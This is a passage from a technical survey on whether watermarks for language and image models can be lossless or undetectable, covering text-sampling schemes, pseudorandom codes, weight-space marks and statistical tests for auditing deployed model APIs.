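Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022, which Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, also use as a component. Let π_j be the probability that the model gives to token j. The owner uses the key and the last few tokens of the text to compute a number μ_j between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then chooses the token with the smallest value of

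−log(μ_j)/π_j.

If the numbers μ_j are random, each score follows an exponential distribution with rate π_j. The chance that a given score is the smallest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates sum to 1, so the rule picks token j with probability exactly π_j.

The owner can recompute the numbers and check whether the chosen tokens had unusually high ones. For unrelated text, −log(1 − μ) averages 1 per token. When two tokens are equally likely, the rule picks the one with the higher μ, which raises the average to 1.5. Summed over 100 such choices, the score would be about 150, while unrelated text would average 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

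But the same context always produces the same numbers. Suppose a user asks for a coin flip and the model gives "heads" and "tails" equal probability. Half of all possible keys produce "heads", so the first answer has the right distribution over a random choice of key. But if the user asks ten times under one fixed key, all ten answers are the same. An unmarked model would give ten matching answers with probability 2/2^10, or about 0.2%. A player who says "marked" whenever all ten answers match therefore has an advantage of about 0.998.

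This is the difference between distortion-free and undetectable watermarks. A watermark is distortion-free if, for every prompt x and response y,

E_k[Pr(y | x, k)] = p(y | x),

where p is the unmarked model's probability and E_k is the average over keys. The condition covers one response. Undetectability covers any polynomial number of responses under the same key, including responses to prompts that the player chose after seeing earlier ones. Gunn and colleagues give an extreme example of the gap. A provider could fix all the random numbers once and for all, so that each prompt has only one possible response. Each response on its own would have the right distribution, but asking again would be pointless.

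SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and uses to mark text from its Gemini models, divides this gap into levels. They can be compared by what happens when a user sends one prompt ten times:

| Requirement | What matches the unmarked model | Ten answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token non-distortion | each next token, averaged over keys | may all be the same |
| Single-sequence non-distortion (distortion-free) | one whole response, averaged over keys | may all be the same |
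| K-sequence non-distortion | K responses taken together, averaged over keys | vary normally if K is at least 10 |
| Undetectability | any polynomial number of responses, up to a negligible advantage | vary normally |

The first two levels differ because a context can recur within a single response. If a poem repeats a line, the scheme reuses its random numbers and picks the same next word again. To meet the second level, SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked when the few tokens before it have already served as context in that response. Google's deployed version aims for this level, which preserves the distribution of a single response but can make several responses less varied.

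Kuditipudi and colleagues (2024) instead use a long list of random numbers as the key. The model takes the numbers in order from a random starting point, returning to the top when the list runs out. The scheme is distortion-free, and the detector can still line up the text with the list after someone has inserted or deleted words. But with a list of λ numbers, a prompt has only about λ different responses, one for each starting point. If λ were 256, there would be a 53% chance that at least two out of 20 responses to the same prompt were identical word for word. An unmarked model would almost never repeat a long response.

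Wang and Shang let the generator jump to any of the next d places in the list instead of always moving to the next one. The number of possible responses then grows as d^n, where n is the length of the response. This practical scheme makes repeats much rarer, but their proof of undetectability covers only a separate, theoretical construction based on a variant of learning parity with noise (LPN).

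*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) introduced the stronger requirement and a scheme that meets it. The model generates the beginning of each response using true random numbers. Once this opening is unpredictable enough, the scheme combines it with the key to produce the random numbers for the rest. Asking the same question again gives a new opening and therefore new numbers.

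If the opening contains λ bits of unpredictability, each possible opening has probability at most about 2^−λ. The chance that two of q responses share an opening is then at most about q²/2^(λ+1). With λ = 128 and a trillion responses, that is about 1.5 × 10^−15. But short or predictable answers end before the marked part begins. If each token contributed one bit, the first 128 tokens of every response would be unmarked. Editing the opening also destroys the seed that the detector needs.

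### Using a pseudorandom code in text

PRCs don't need an intact opening, but a codeword is harder to embed in text than in the noise used to generate an image. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, 2026) describes the standard method, which breaks the choice of each token into yes-or-no decisions that can each carry one bit of the codeword. GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, needs 16 decisions per token.

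Let p be the model's probability of a 1 at some decision, and let m be the smaller of p and 1 − p. The generator outputs a 1 with probability p + m if the code bit is 1 and p − m if it is 0. Code bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average probability is p, as in the unmarked model.

For example, with p = 0.7, the generator always outputs a 1 when the code bit is 1 and does so 40% of the time when the code bit is 0, which averages to 70%. The output differs from the code bit 20% of the time, and the error-correcting code has to correct these errors. With p = 1, the generator always outputs a 1, so the output differs from the code bit half the time and carries no information about it.

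Much ordinary text is close to that second case. Liu and Sakzad found that 36% of GPT-2's decisions and 65% of those of the larger Llama-2-7B had an error rate of at least 49%. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) implemented the parity-check version for a language model. At reasonable text quality the mark was lossless, but the text was so predictable that even the owner's detector could not find the mark.

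### What may the player know?

Recent definitions spell out the player's powers more fully. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, give the player the weights of the image model and let it choose polynomially many prompts, each based on the earlier pictures. For a random key k, the condition is

| Pr[A^{Wat_k} = 1] − Pr[A^{Gen} = 1] | ≤ negl(λ),

where Wat_k returns marked pictures and Gen returns pictures made from fresh noise. A player limited to one query gives the weaker condition of distortion-freeness, so a single game covers both. Knowing the weights doesn't defeat the mark, because the key is in the software that draws the starting noise. The player must not have that software.

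The same paper adds a second message to Gunn and colleagues' watermark and to Gaussian Shading++. This message describes the picture, so the owner can tell when someone has copied the mark onto a different one. The method stores the message in the magnitudes of the starting noise, which neither watermark uses. It masks each bit with a pseudorandom one and changes the magnitudes in a way that preserves their distribution. It also gives every picture an index that the owner never reuses, which avoids repeating a key stream.

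The player may also hold part of the key. If the owner lets everyone check for the mark, it cannot be undetectable, because a player could run the detector. Yang and colleagues therefore drop the claim of losslessness for the publicly verifiable version of Gaussian Shading++. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, propose a compromise in which each detection key works only for certain kinds of output.

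For example, a conference could give each area chair a key for papers in the chair's subject. The chair could find the mark in those papers, but marked papers on other subjects would look unmarked. The guessing game is then about outputs that the player's key does not cover. The construction uses a pseudorandom function whose owner can issue restricted keys, and a classifier that assigns each output to a subject. The analysis assumes that two outputs from the same prompt have only a negligible chance of being assigned to different subjects. That is a demanding assumption for a prompt such as "write me an essay", which doesn't specify a subject.

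### How secure are the codes at practical sizes?

The security theorems hold for sufficiently long codes, but a picture or a chatbot's answer has a limited length. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied the parity-check code with parameters used or suggested in earlier papers. Their most efficient attack detected the watermark in about 2^22 (four million) operations, which takes a modern computer well under a second. For the image version, detection took fewer than 2^46 operations, far below the usual security target of 2^128.

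These attacks target the code's public-key form, in which anyone can add a mark but only the owner can detect one. They search the public half of the key, a table, for the hidden checks or other irregularities. The table alone was sometimes enough to reveal the mark. With three or four bits per check, the key generator suggested for text almost always produced weak keys. A service that keeps both halves of the key secret is not exposed to these attacks, but an owner who publishes the table so that others can add the mark cannot claim losslessness at these sizes.

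Liu and Sakzad attack a newer PRC without knowing any part of the key. This PRC uses Reed–Solomon codes, in which a codeword is a list of n values of a secret polynomial. If the polynomial is determined by k numbers, two different codewords can agree in at most k − 1 places, while two random strings have no such limit. The owner then shuffles the positions and relabels the symbols at each position, in the same way for every codeword. This doesn't change the number of places where two codewords agree, so a player can test for the watermark by counting agreements between pairs of responses.

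Noise from the language model makes the difference harder to detect, so the player needs many responses. For 300-word responses, the attack needs between 2^29 (about 540 million) and 2^58 responses under a single key, depending on the model and on how much noise later editing adds. The player also has to compare every pair of responses, about 10^17 pairs at the lower figure, and know which of the model's decisions carry bits of the code. In a small test with codewords of only 17 symbols, 1,000 responses from GPT-2 or 500 from Llama-2-7B were enough to separate marked from unmarked text almost perfectly.

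The attack does not refute the conjecture that the code's security rests on, because the number of operations it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the code's length. Raising that number to 2^128 would require a response of about 1,000 to 1,600 words with GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 words with Llama-2-7B.

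## What changes when the adversary can read the model?

The guarantee for a branch watermark covers people who can only send queries. But a company that publishes its weights gives every downloader white-box access, and an employee or a thief may have the serving code as well. For someone who can read the model, the guarantee divides into two questions:

1. Can the reader find an input on which the marked model behaves differently from the same model without the mark?
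2. Can the reader tell that the model carries a mark at all?

A mark can leave every answer unchanged and still be visible to an adversary who reads the model. For example, if the owner adds the comment "property of Acme" to the model's code, the marked and unmarked models give the same answer to every input because comments don't affect the answers, but anyone who opens the file can see the mark.

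For the opposite case, suppose the owner retrains the model from a new random starting point and keeps that starting point as the key. To check a suspect copy, the owner would repeat the training and compare the results, which is possible in principle but would take a lot of computation. Nobody can tell that the new model carries a mark, because it comes from ordinary training, but it answers some inputs differently from the old model.

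### White-box undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues turn the second question into a definition. The player A receives a complete description of the model, such as the full list of a network's weights and connections. The mark is white-box undetectable if, for every efficient A,

| Pr[A(h_n) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃_n) = 1] | ≤ n^{−ω(1)},

where h_n comes from ordinary training and h̃_n is the altered model. The only difference from the black-box condition is that A reads the model instead of sending it queries.

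White-box undetectability implies the black-box kind, because a reader can run the model. Take any black-box player B and build a reader from it:

1. The reader receives the model's description and starts B.
2. Whenever B sends an input, the reader runs the model on it and returns the answer.
3. The reader repeats B's final guess.

The reader has exactly the same advantage as B. If every efficient reader has a negligible advantage, so does every efficient black-box player.

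The description the adversary reads must include everything that produces the answers. For example, if an image service hides a mark in its random numbers, an adversary who reads only the weights learns nothing about the mark, although customers might still notice it in the pictures.

The reverse implication fails. The comment in the code gives a black-box player an advantage of 0 and a reader an advantage of 1.

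Goldwasser and colleagues note that scrambling the program with indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't guarantee white-box undetectability. A scrambled program would also attract attention, because it doesn't look like anything that ordinary training produces. But Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice-based result for Random Fourier Features proves that white-box undetectability is possible for one restricted class of models.

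### Branch watermarks with a MAC or a signature

A branch watermark that uses a MAC fails both tests. The service's code contains the key, so an adversary who reads the code can copy the key and make triggers. The adversary can also see the detector.

The owner loses secrecy and also the ability to prove ownership, because evidence of ownership is convincing only if nobody else could have made it. In the concealed version of the branch watermark, the code that produces the evidence also uses the key. A dishonest company with that code could run a cheap model and add false evidence that it is the expensive one.

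With a signature, the code contains only the public key. The reader can see the checking routine and delete it, so the answer to the second question is still yes. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient reader can find an input on which the two models differ, because such an input contains a valid signature, which the reader would have had to forge. Unlike the proof for MACs, this argument holds even if the reader has the complete code, because a forger could write that code using only the public key.

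The public key also improves the black-box guarantee slightly. The forger can use it to identify the trigger among the q requests instead of guessing, so the limit on the advantage falls from q × ε to ε.

If the signature scheme is strongly unforgeable, even a reader who has also logged some of the owner's triggers can't make a new one.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that resistance to forged triggers is worth having, arguing that an adversary who can read the model will notice the extra structure and remove it. They are right if the aim is to prove ownership against a thief, because deleting the branch leaves the model undamaged. But the protection is useful when the reader is an auditor or an employee. An auditor could confirm from the code that ordinary customers receive the model's own answers, without being able to trigger the watermark. An employee who leaked the code would not leak a way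 to make triggers.

Even then, a leak would help dishonest resellers. Anyone with the public key can recognise the owner's triggers and forward them to another model. If the service also holds a secret for producing concealed evidence, the leak exposes that secret as well.

The designer can try to disguise the branch by building the signature check into the network itself. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is possible, and that for some signature schemes the check needs only about four layers. They expect such a network to look more natural than one with a separate program beside it, but they do not prove that it is undetectable.

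### Changing the weights but not the function

A mark in the weights has no separate branch to find. Some of these marks use the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function. The simplest case is a single artificial neuron, or unit, with the common activation function ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Compare

2 · ReLU(3x) and 1 · ReLU(6x).

A ReLU unit with no bias, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 outputs 6x when its input x is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit with weights 6 and 1 does the same. In general, the owner can multiply the incoming weight by any positive number c and divide the outgoing weight by c without changing the output. The owner could store one bit in the unit by using the weights 3 and 2 for a 0 and the weights 6 and 1 for a 1.

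Fernandez and colleagues do something similar in language models, where a normalisation step multiplies each number by a learned scale before the next layer. They change these scales by factors between 0.1 and 10 and adjust the next layer to compensate.

Another method uses the attention mechanism, which decides how much each token should draw on the others. The model computes a query and a key for every token (this "key" is unrelated to the watermark's) and multiplies queries by keys. If z holds the tokens' internal representations, the scores are

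(z W_Q)(z W_K)ᵀ = z W_Q W_Kᵀ zᵀ.

The owner replaces W_Q with W_Q P and W_K with W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹, where P is any invertible matrix. The middle of the product becomes W_Q P P⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, and P cancels.

The model's design limits the choice of P. Many language models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. In these models, P can only rotate and rescale pairs of coordinates. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) adds that extra normalisation of queries and keys affects which changes are possible.

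In exact arithmetic, these marks pass the first test because no input makes the marked and unmarked models give different outputs. Whether they pass the second depends on the kind of change. Ordinary training draws the starting weights of all units in a layer at random from the same distribution and treats the units alike, so every order of the finished units is equally likely. If the owner picks a shuffle at random, the shuffled network has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary one. A reader who sees one copy and has no other version for comparison then has an advantage of 0, however much computing power they have.

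Rescaling is easier to spot because training usually leaves the scales within a layer fairly similar, while factors from 0.1 to 10 can make one scale a hundred times as large as another.

### What rounding does

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so two formulas that are equal on paper can give different results. In a common 16-bit format, whole numbers above 2,048 go up in steps of two. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, so

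(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

Shuffling the units changes the order in which the next layer adds their outputs, which can change the total. Rescaling can introduce error because each new weight has to be rounded again. Scaling by a power of two avoids this because it changes only the exponent, which the computer stores separately from the number's digits. For example, rewriting 2 · ReLU(3x) as 1 · ReLU(6x) causes no rounding error unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format. Within that range, an owner who used only powers of two could rescale a network and leave its output exactly the same.

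Fernandez and colleagues did not restrict their factors in this way. Rescaling changed 0.24% of the model's predictions and the attention method changed 0.18%, similar to the 0.2% for shuffling. Combining all three changed 1.77%, almost three times the sum of the separate changes.

Rounding differences can be much smaller than this. *SELF* (2025), which proposes a method for recognising copied models, reordered the weights of the language model OPT-1.3B. The logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, changed by only 8.21 × 10^−5. If no logit changed by more than that, a player who sees one randomly drawn token has an advantage of at most about 0.00004. To tell the two versions apart reliably, the player would need hundreds of millions of tokens and exact knowledge of the original probabilities.

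This advantage is not negligible in the formal sense, because a longer key doesn't reduce it. But the same model also rounds differently on different hardware, so a customer who noticed such a change would have little reason to blame a watermark.

### Marks that depend on order or scale

These marks are easy to erase because of the same symmetry that makes them harmless. A thief who receives the weights 6 and 1 can change them to 1.5 and 4, which destroys the stored bit and leaves every answer the same. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their marks survive further training and compression, but a malicious user who knows the method can apply new shuffles and scales without hurting the model's performance. The owner could then still show that the model is a copy, but not who leaked it.

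Recent work on related problems confirms this. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that randomly reshuffling a model's units erases malicious content hidden in their order. *FNF* (2026) reports that shuffling and rescaling can disguise a stolen model from any check that compares weights directly.

A thief can also change the number of units. For example, two copies of a unit with outgoing weights of 0.4 and 0.6 can replace a single unit with an outgoing weight of 1. A verifier that expects the mark at particular positions will then look in the wrong places. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reverse such changes. Its program, CANON, runs test inputs through the network, finds units that do nothing, cancel one another or duplicate others, and merges or removes them. It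 then adjusts every later layer that used their outputs.

CANON made the watermark readable again after every attack it was tested against. But the tests covered convolutional networks, which mostly process images. CANON doesn't carry its corrections through attention or layer normalisation, so the result does not extend to today's language models.

A more direct solution is to put the mark in something the thief's changes preserve. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) builds its mark from combinations of weights that stay the same under shuffling, rescaling and the attention method. In the ReLU example, that combination is the product of the two weights, which is 6 in every version.

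But the product also determines what the unit computes, so the owner can't store a message in it without changing the function. More generally, a mark that survives every rewrite that preserves the function is a property of the function itself, so the owner can add it only by changing some outputs. A mark in the weights can therefore be exactly lossless or immune to all such rewrites, but not both.

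### Small secret changes to the outputs

Other designers accept a small change in the outputs. Their marks depend on more than the order of the units, and some can be read from generated text or pictures.

A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, which can include a fixed amount called a bias. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds a random number to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers is the key. A positive number makes its token slightly more common in everything the model writes, and a negative one makes it rarer. To check a text, the owner adds up the key's numbers for each distinct token in it. The total should be close to zero for unrelated text and clearly positive for marked text.

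They tested OPT models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on responses of up to 300 tokens. When ε was at least 0.5, the detector recognised at least 80% of the smaller model's marked responses. They measured quality by having another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, score responses out of 100. The 60 unmarked responses averaged 59.933. The scores for marked responses appear only in graphs, and the paper describes them as similar.

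Christ and colleagues prove two other properties. Text written without knowledge of the key almost never passes the check. Under certain assumptions, an adversary who doesn't know the original biases can't remove the mark without damaging the model much more than the mark did. Neither theorem establishes that the mark preserves quality.

A simple test shows that this mark is not lossless. Suppose the original model gives "heads" and "tails" equal probability when a user asks for a coin flip. With ε = 0.5, the difference between the two secret numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.71. A difference of that size makes one answer about twice as likely as the other (67% against 33%). In 100 requests, the more common answer would come up about 67 times, more than three standard deviations above the 50 expected from the original model. The noise is the same in every response, so asking more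 often makes the mark easier to detect.

**Noise inside the network.** Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add Gaussian noise to the weights of a single feed-forward layer and keep the noise ξ as the key. To check a text y written in response to a prompt x, the owner computes the gradient g of log p(y | x) in the original model. The gradient shows which small changes to the layer's weights would make that text more likely. The test statistic is

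ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ ‖g‖),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It measures how closely the secret noise points in the direction of the gradient.

For any text that is independent of the key, ψ follows the standard bell curve exactly, whoever wrote it. If an owner accuses only when ψ exceeds 2.33, about 1% of such texts will lead to a false accusation. This guarantee is useful in plagiarism cases and requires almost no assumptions, but it doesn't address the quality of the text.

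Block and colleagues drop the requirement that marked text have nearly the same distribution as unmarked text. They argue that the requirement is stricter than necessary because human readers can't notice small differences, and they report "essentially no loss in model quality". This is reasonable if only how the text reads matters, but losslessness also has to hold against a program that collects thousands of responses and looks for a pattern.

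**Noise followed by training.** *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) adds weak GaussMark noise to the model and then trains it by reinforcement learning. The reward for the text it writes is ψ minus a penalty for poor writing, which compares the model with human text or a stronger model. Penalising distance from the original model instead gave results no better than GaussMark at the same quality, so MarkTune's improvement depends on letting the model move away from the original.

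The table gives their comparison on two models and two tasks. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model of the same family predicts the text (lower is better). Detection is the share of marked 200-token responses that the owner recognises at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model and task | Perplexity, unmarked | Perplexity, GaussMark | Perplexity, MarkTune | Detection, GaussMark | Detection, MarkTune |
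|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, news | 4.92 | 5.16 | 5.04 | 78.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, questions | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 73.4% | 94.2% |
| Llama2-7B, news | 6.55 | 6.78 | 6.75 | 71.2% | 98.2% |
| Llama2-7B, questions | 7.86 | 8.13 | 8.19 | 62.2% | 93.0% |

GaussMark raised perplexity by 3% to 6% and MarkTune by 2% to 4%. MarkTune was much easier to detect in all four cases, although its text scored slightly worse than GaussMark's in the last case. Both lost very little accuracy on a test of general knowledge, but MarkTune did substantially better than GaussMark on mathematics and programming tests.

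A model's output can have good perplexity and still have a serious fault. In the same comparison, Aaronson's scheme for choosing tokens had a perplexity of 4.89 on the first task, slightly better than the unmarked model. But 18% of the three-token sequences in its responses were repeats, compared with 4% without a watermark.

Zhao, Wu and Block also prove a limit on how far GaussMark moves the output distribution:

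E[KL] ≤ C σ² d.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here d is the number of altered weights, and C depends on how sensitive the model is to changes in them. The square appears because the divergence has its minimum at zero noise, so a small change has no first-order effect.

This is the closest any of these papers comes to proving that quality is preserved, but it falls well short of losslessness. The proof gives no value for C. Because the noise is also the key, a longer key alters more weights and raises the limit. The owner could compensate with weaker noise, but the mark would then be harder to detect.

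Someone with the original weights can detect GaussMark without the key by collecting many responses and computing the gradient for each. If the responses come from the original model, the gradients average to zero. If they come from the marked model, the same noise affects every response, so the gradients tend to share a direction, which becomes clear with enough responses.

*AngelFingerprint* marks Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, by training it to hide a numerical summary of each written editing instruction in the edited picture. The training produces a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a compact set of changes that the owner can merge into the existing weights. A separate network, the extractor, reads the summary back. Given 200 possible instructions, it identified the right one 86% of the time.

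Two measures preserve the pictures' appearance. The training penalises differences from the original model's predictions, and the extractor sees only medium-sized detail, so the adapter gains nothing by changing the broad shapes and colours. The results were:

| Measure (lower is better) | Without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|
| FID, compared with real edited pictures | 158.6 | 164.8 |
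| KID × 1,000, a similar measure | 8.47 | 13.62 |

Marked and unmarked versions of the same edit had an average distance of 0.221 on DreamSim, which measures how different two pictures look to people. The mark leaves a faint grid-like texture that is hard to see without close inspection.

*AngelFingerprint* calls its mark "white-box stealthy", meaning that the marked model has the same architecture and runs the same code as the original. This removes the most obvious clue, an extra module. But the paper doesn't prove that the marked weights look like those of an ordinary model, or test whether a classifier could learn to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. It also doesn't prove anything about the pictures' quality, which it only measures.

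### When the original is public

All these marks in the weights lose white-box undetectability once the original model is public. An adversary can compare the two files and call the model marked if any weight differs. This test has a distinguishing advantage of 1, even against a shuffle of the weights that leaves every answer unchanged. White-box undetectability therefore makes sense only when the baseline is a random product of ordinary training rather than a single known file.

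The owner might claim that the differences come from ordinary further training. The pattern of differences can contradict this:

- **Shuffling.** A reader who matches each unit with its counterpart in the original finds the same units in a new order, and ordinary training doesn't reorder units.
- **GaussMark.** The differences look like random noise in one layer, and every other layer is identical.
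- **AngelFingerprint.** The differences have the form of a LoRA. Many people adapt image models in the same way for innocent reasons, so this shows that someone has modified the model but not that it carries a mark.

The owner can avoid the comparison by marking the model before its first release and keeping the original secret. This is practical for a company that trains its own model, but not for someone who adapts a public one. GaussMark's detector needs the original weights anyway, so the owner has to store them securely. The published experiments used public models such as OPT, Llama and Stable Diffusion, so an adversary could compare the marked models with the originals.

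Comparing two marked copies can also reveal the mark. Suppose two customers of the provider in Fernandez and colleagues' scheme compare their 7-billion-parameter models. Each of the 64 blocks has 256 possible shuffles, so two random marks use the same shuffle in only 0.25 blocks on average. The customers would see almost immediately that their copies differ, although each copy looks ordinary on its own.

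The table assumes that the adversary has one marked copy with all its code, but not the original. For marks that change the output probabilities, a "differing input" is a prompt for which those probabilities change.

| Watermark | Lossless with black-box access? | Can a reader find a differing input? | Can a reader tell that it carries a mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch with a MAC | yes, proved | yes, the code contains the key | yes, the detector is visible |
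| Branch with a signature | yes, proved | no, proved | yes, the detector is visible |
| Shuffled units | yes, apart from rounding | no, apart from rounding | no, if training treats all units alike |
| Rescaled units | yes, apart from rounding | no, apart from rounding | probably, from the unusual scales |
| Noise on final biases (Christ and colleagues) | no | yes, almost any prompt | yes, if such models normally have no final biases |
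| GaussMark | no | yes, almost any prompt | unknown |
| MarkTune | no | yes, almost any prompt | unknown |
| AngelFingerprint | no, the pictures change measurably | yes, almost any edit | unknown |

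## How can the claim be tested on a deployed model?

Testing can disprove the claim that a watermark is lossless, but can't prove it. One efficient test that distinguishes the marked model from the baseline is enough to disprove the claim. If a test finds no difference, another efficient test still might, so establishing the claim requires a proof that covers every efficient test.

A test's power is the probability that it flags a model that differs from the baseline, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags the baseline itself. The distinguishing advantage is the power minus the false-alarm rate. A test with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

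"Negligible" describes how the advantage shrinks as keys get longer. A deployed model has a key of only one length, so no single measurement on it can strictly contradict the claim. But if a few thousand queries give an advantage of 0.9 against that key, the mark is not lossless in any sense that matters to the model's users.

### How many test items?

Suppose the baseline is known to answer 92% of inputs correctly, and a tester wants to know whether the marked model scores 92% or 91%. The tester sends n random items and says "marked" if the score falls below a threshold between the two. For 5% errors on each side, both accuracies must lie 1.645 standard deviations from the threshold, so

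n = 1.645² × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)².

With p₀ = 0.92 and p₁ = 0.91, this gives about 8,400 items and a threshold of about 91.5%. With p₁ = 0.919, it gives about 800,000 items. A gap one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many items, and a gap of 2^−128 would need about 2^256 items. If the tester must also measure the baseline's accuracy on separate items, the one-point gap takes about 16,800 items for each model.

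Comparing total scores wastes most of the evidence. An item that the marked model newly gets wrong cancels one that it newly gets right, and a sample may contain more hard items than usual. Sending the same items to both models and comparing the answers one by one removes both problems. If the models are deterministic, a single different answer shows that they differ.

A one-percentage-point gap in accuracy means the models disagree on at least 1% of inputs. The chance of missing every disagreement in n inputs is then at most 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299.

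| Accuracy of the marked model (baseline 92%) | Items needed when comparing scores | Items needed when comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 8,400 | at most about 300 |
| 91.9% | 800,000 | at most about 3,000 |
| 91.99% | 80 million | at most about 30,000 |

Pairing also helps a tester who cares only about accuracy. If 2% of items go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, about 3,200 shared items are enough to detect the one-point loss.

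By the same arithmetic, a tester who sends 10,000 ordinary requests and sees no difference can be 95% confident only that the models disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of such requests. A branch watermark would pass this test. A service that names its owner whenever a request ends with "property of Acme" would also pass, even though anyone who knows the phrase can expose the watermark.

If a model samples its answers randomly, the owner can still compare answers one by one by giving the watermarked model and the baseline the same random numbers. *DiFR* (2025), on checking a provider's computations, distinguishes this kind of check from tests that compare only distributions. The check suits a branch watermark, which should return exactly the same text as the baseline, but not a watermark that works by replacing the random numbers.

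### Two-sample tests of model services

An outsider can't choose the service's random numbers, so they have to compare output distributions. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) take one sample of completions from the service and another from a reference, such as a local copy of the weights, and test whether both could have come from the same distribution. Their main experiments used 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. For each passage, they sampled about ten continuations of up to 50 tokens on each side of the comparison.

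The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarity within the samples with similarity between them:

MMD = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 S(P, Q).

Here P is the reference, Q is the service, and S is the average number of positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. Suppose each completion is a single coin flip, and P gives heads 50% of the time while Q gives heads 70%. Two answers from P match with probability 0.5, two from Q with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08, and it would be 0 if the models were the same. To find out how large the MMD can be by chance alone, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the reference.

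At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with rounded weights or a text watermark, an advantage of about 0.72. The watermark favoured words from a secret list that changed with the previous token. The test detected this watermark every time in Llama-3 8B, 62% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 43% of the time in Gemma-2 9B.

The statistic also misses some differences between models, no matter how many samples are taken. Suppose one model answers "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability, and another answers "heads tails" or "tails heads", also with equal probability. "Heads" appears half the time in each position for both models, so the MMD is 0. Yet a single answer is enough to tell which model produced it.

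Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was one provider's service for one model. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A positive result doesn't identify the cause of the difference, which might be rounded weights, a watermark or a mistake in the settings.

Later work found the test less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) used the test to look for rounded weights in a smaller model and found that its power was below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, hardly better than flagging models at random. It also measured large distances between copies of the same model, even when a reputable provider ran one of them, because different serving software produces different text.

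*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. The test scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks the answer's tokens. If the two models are the same, the service's score is equally likely to have any rank among the local scores.

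Both tests work less well when honest providers serve the same model differently. A provider may choose its own temperature (which controls how random the answers are), penalise repeated words or add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) recalibrated the two tests to tolerate 16 to 19 such configurations. With 200 requests, their power to detect a provider that secretly answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model fell to zero.

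*API-TAIL* proposes a test that first measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model. The test then fits one temperature to the whole batch, to absorb changes that affect every answer, and counts the answers that remain highly unusual. At each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Its power was zero in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer with default settings.

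This design would probably miss many text watermarks, because a mark that slightly shifts every answer resembles a change of settings, which the method is meant to ignore. The definition of losslessness avoids this problem because its baseline is the same model, served in the same way but without the watermark. The owner can create that baseline by switching the watermark off, but an outsider usually has no access to it.

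A customer who used the service before the owner added the watermark can compare its current outputs with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) does this with "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. On these prompts the model switches between the two tokens even at temperature 0, when it should always choose the most likely one. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that only one token appears.

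The method looks for border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later collects three more answers to each. On test models, it could usually detect even a single step of further training. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One of these changes, the replacement of Mistral-7B with a different model, was confirmed by an entry in the provider's public log.

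Border inputs might also reveal a watermark that only shuffles a network's neurons, because shuffling changes the order of calculation and therefore the rounding. A branch watermark doesn't change the weights or the order of calculation, so the model should respond to border inputs as it did before.

### Queries that expose text watermarks

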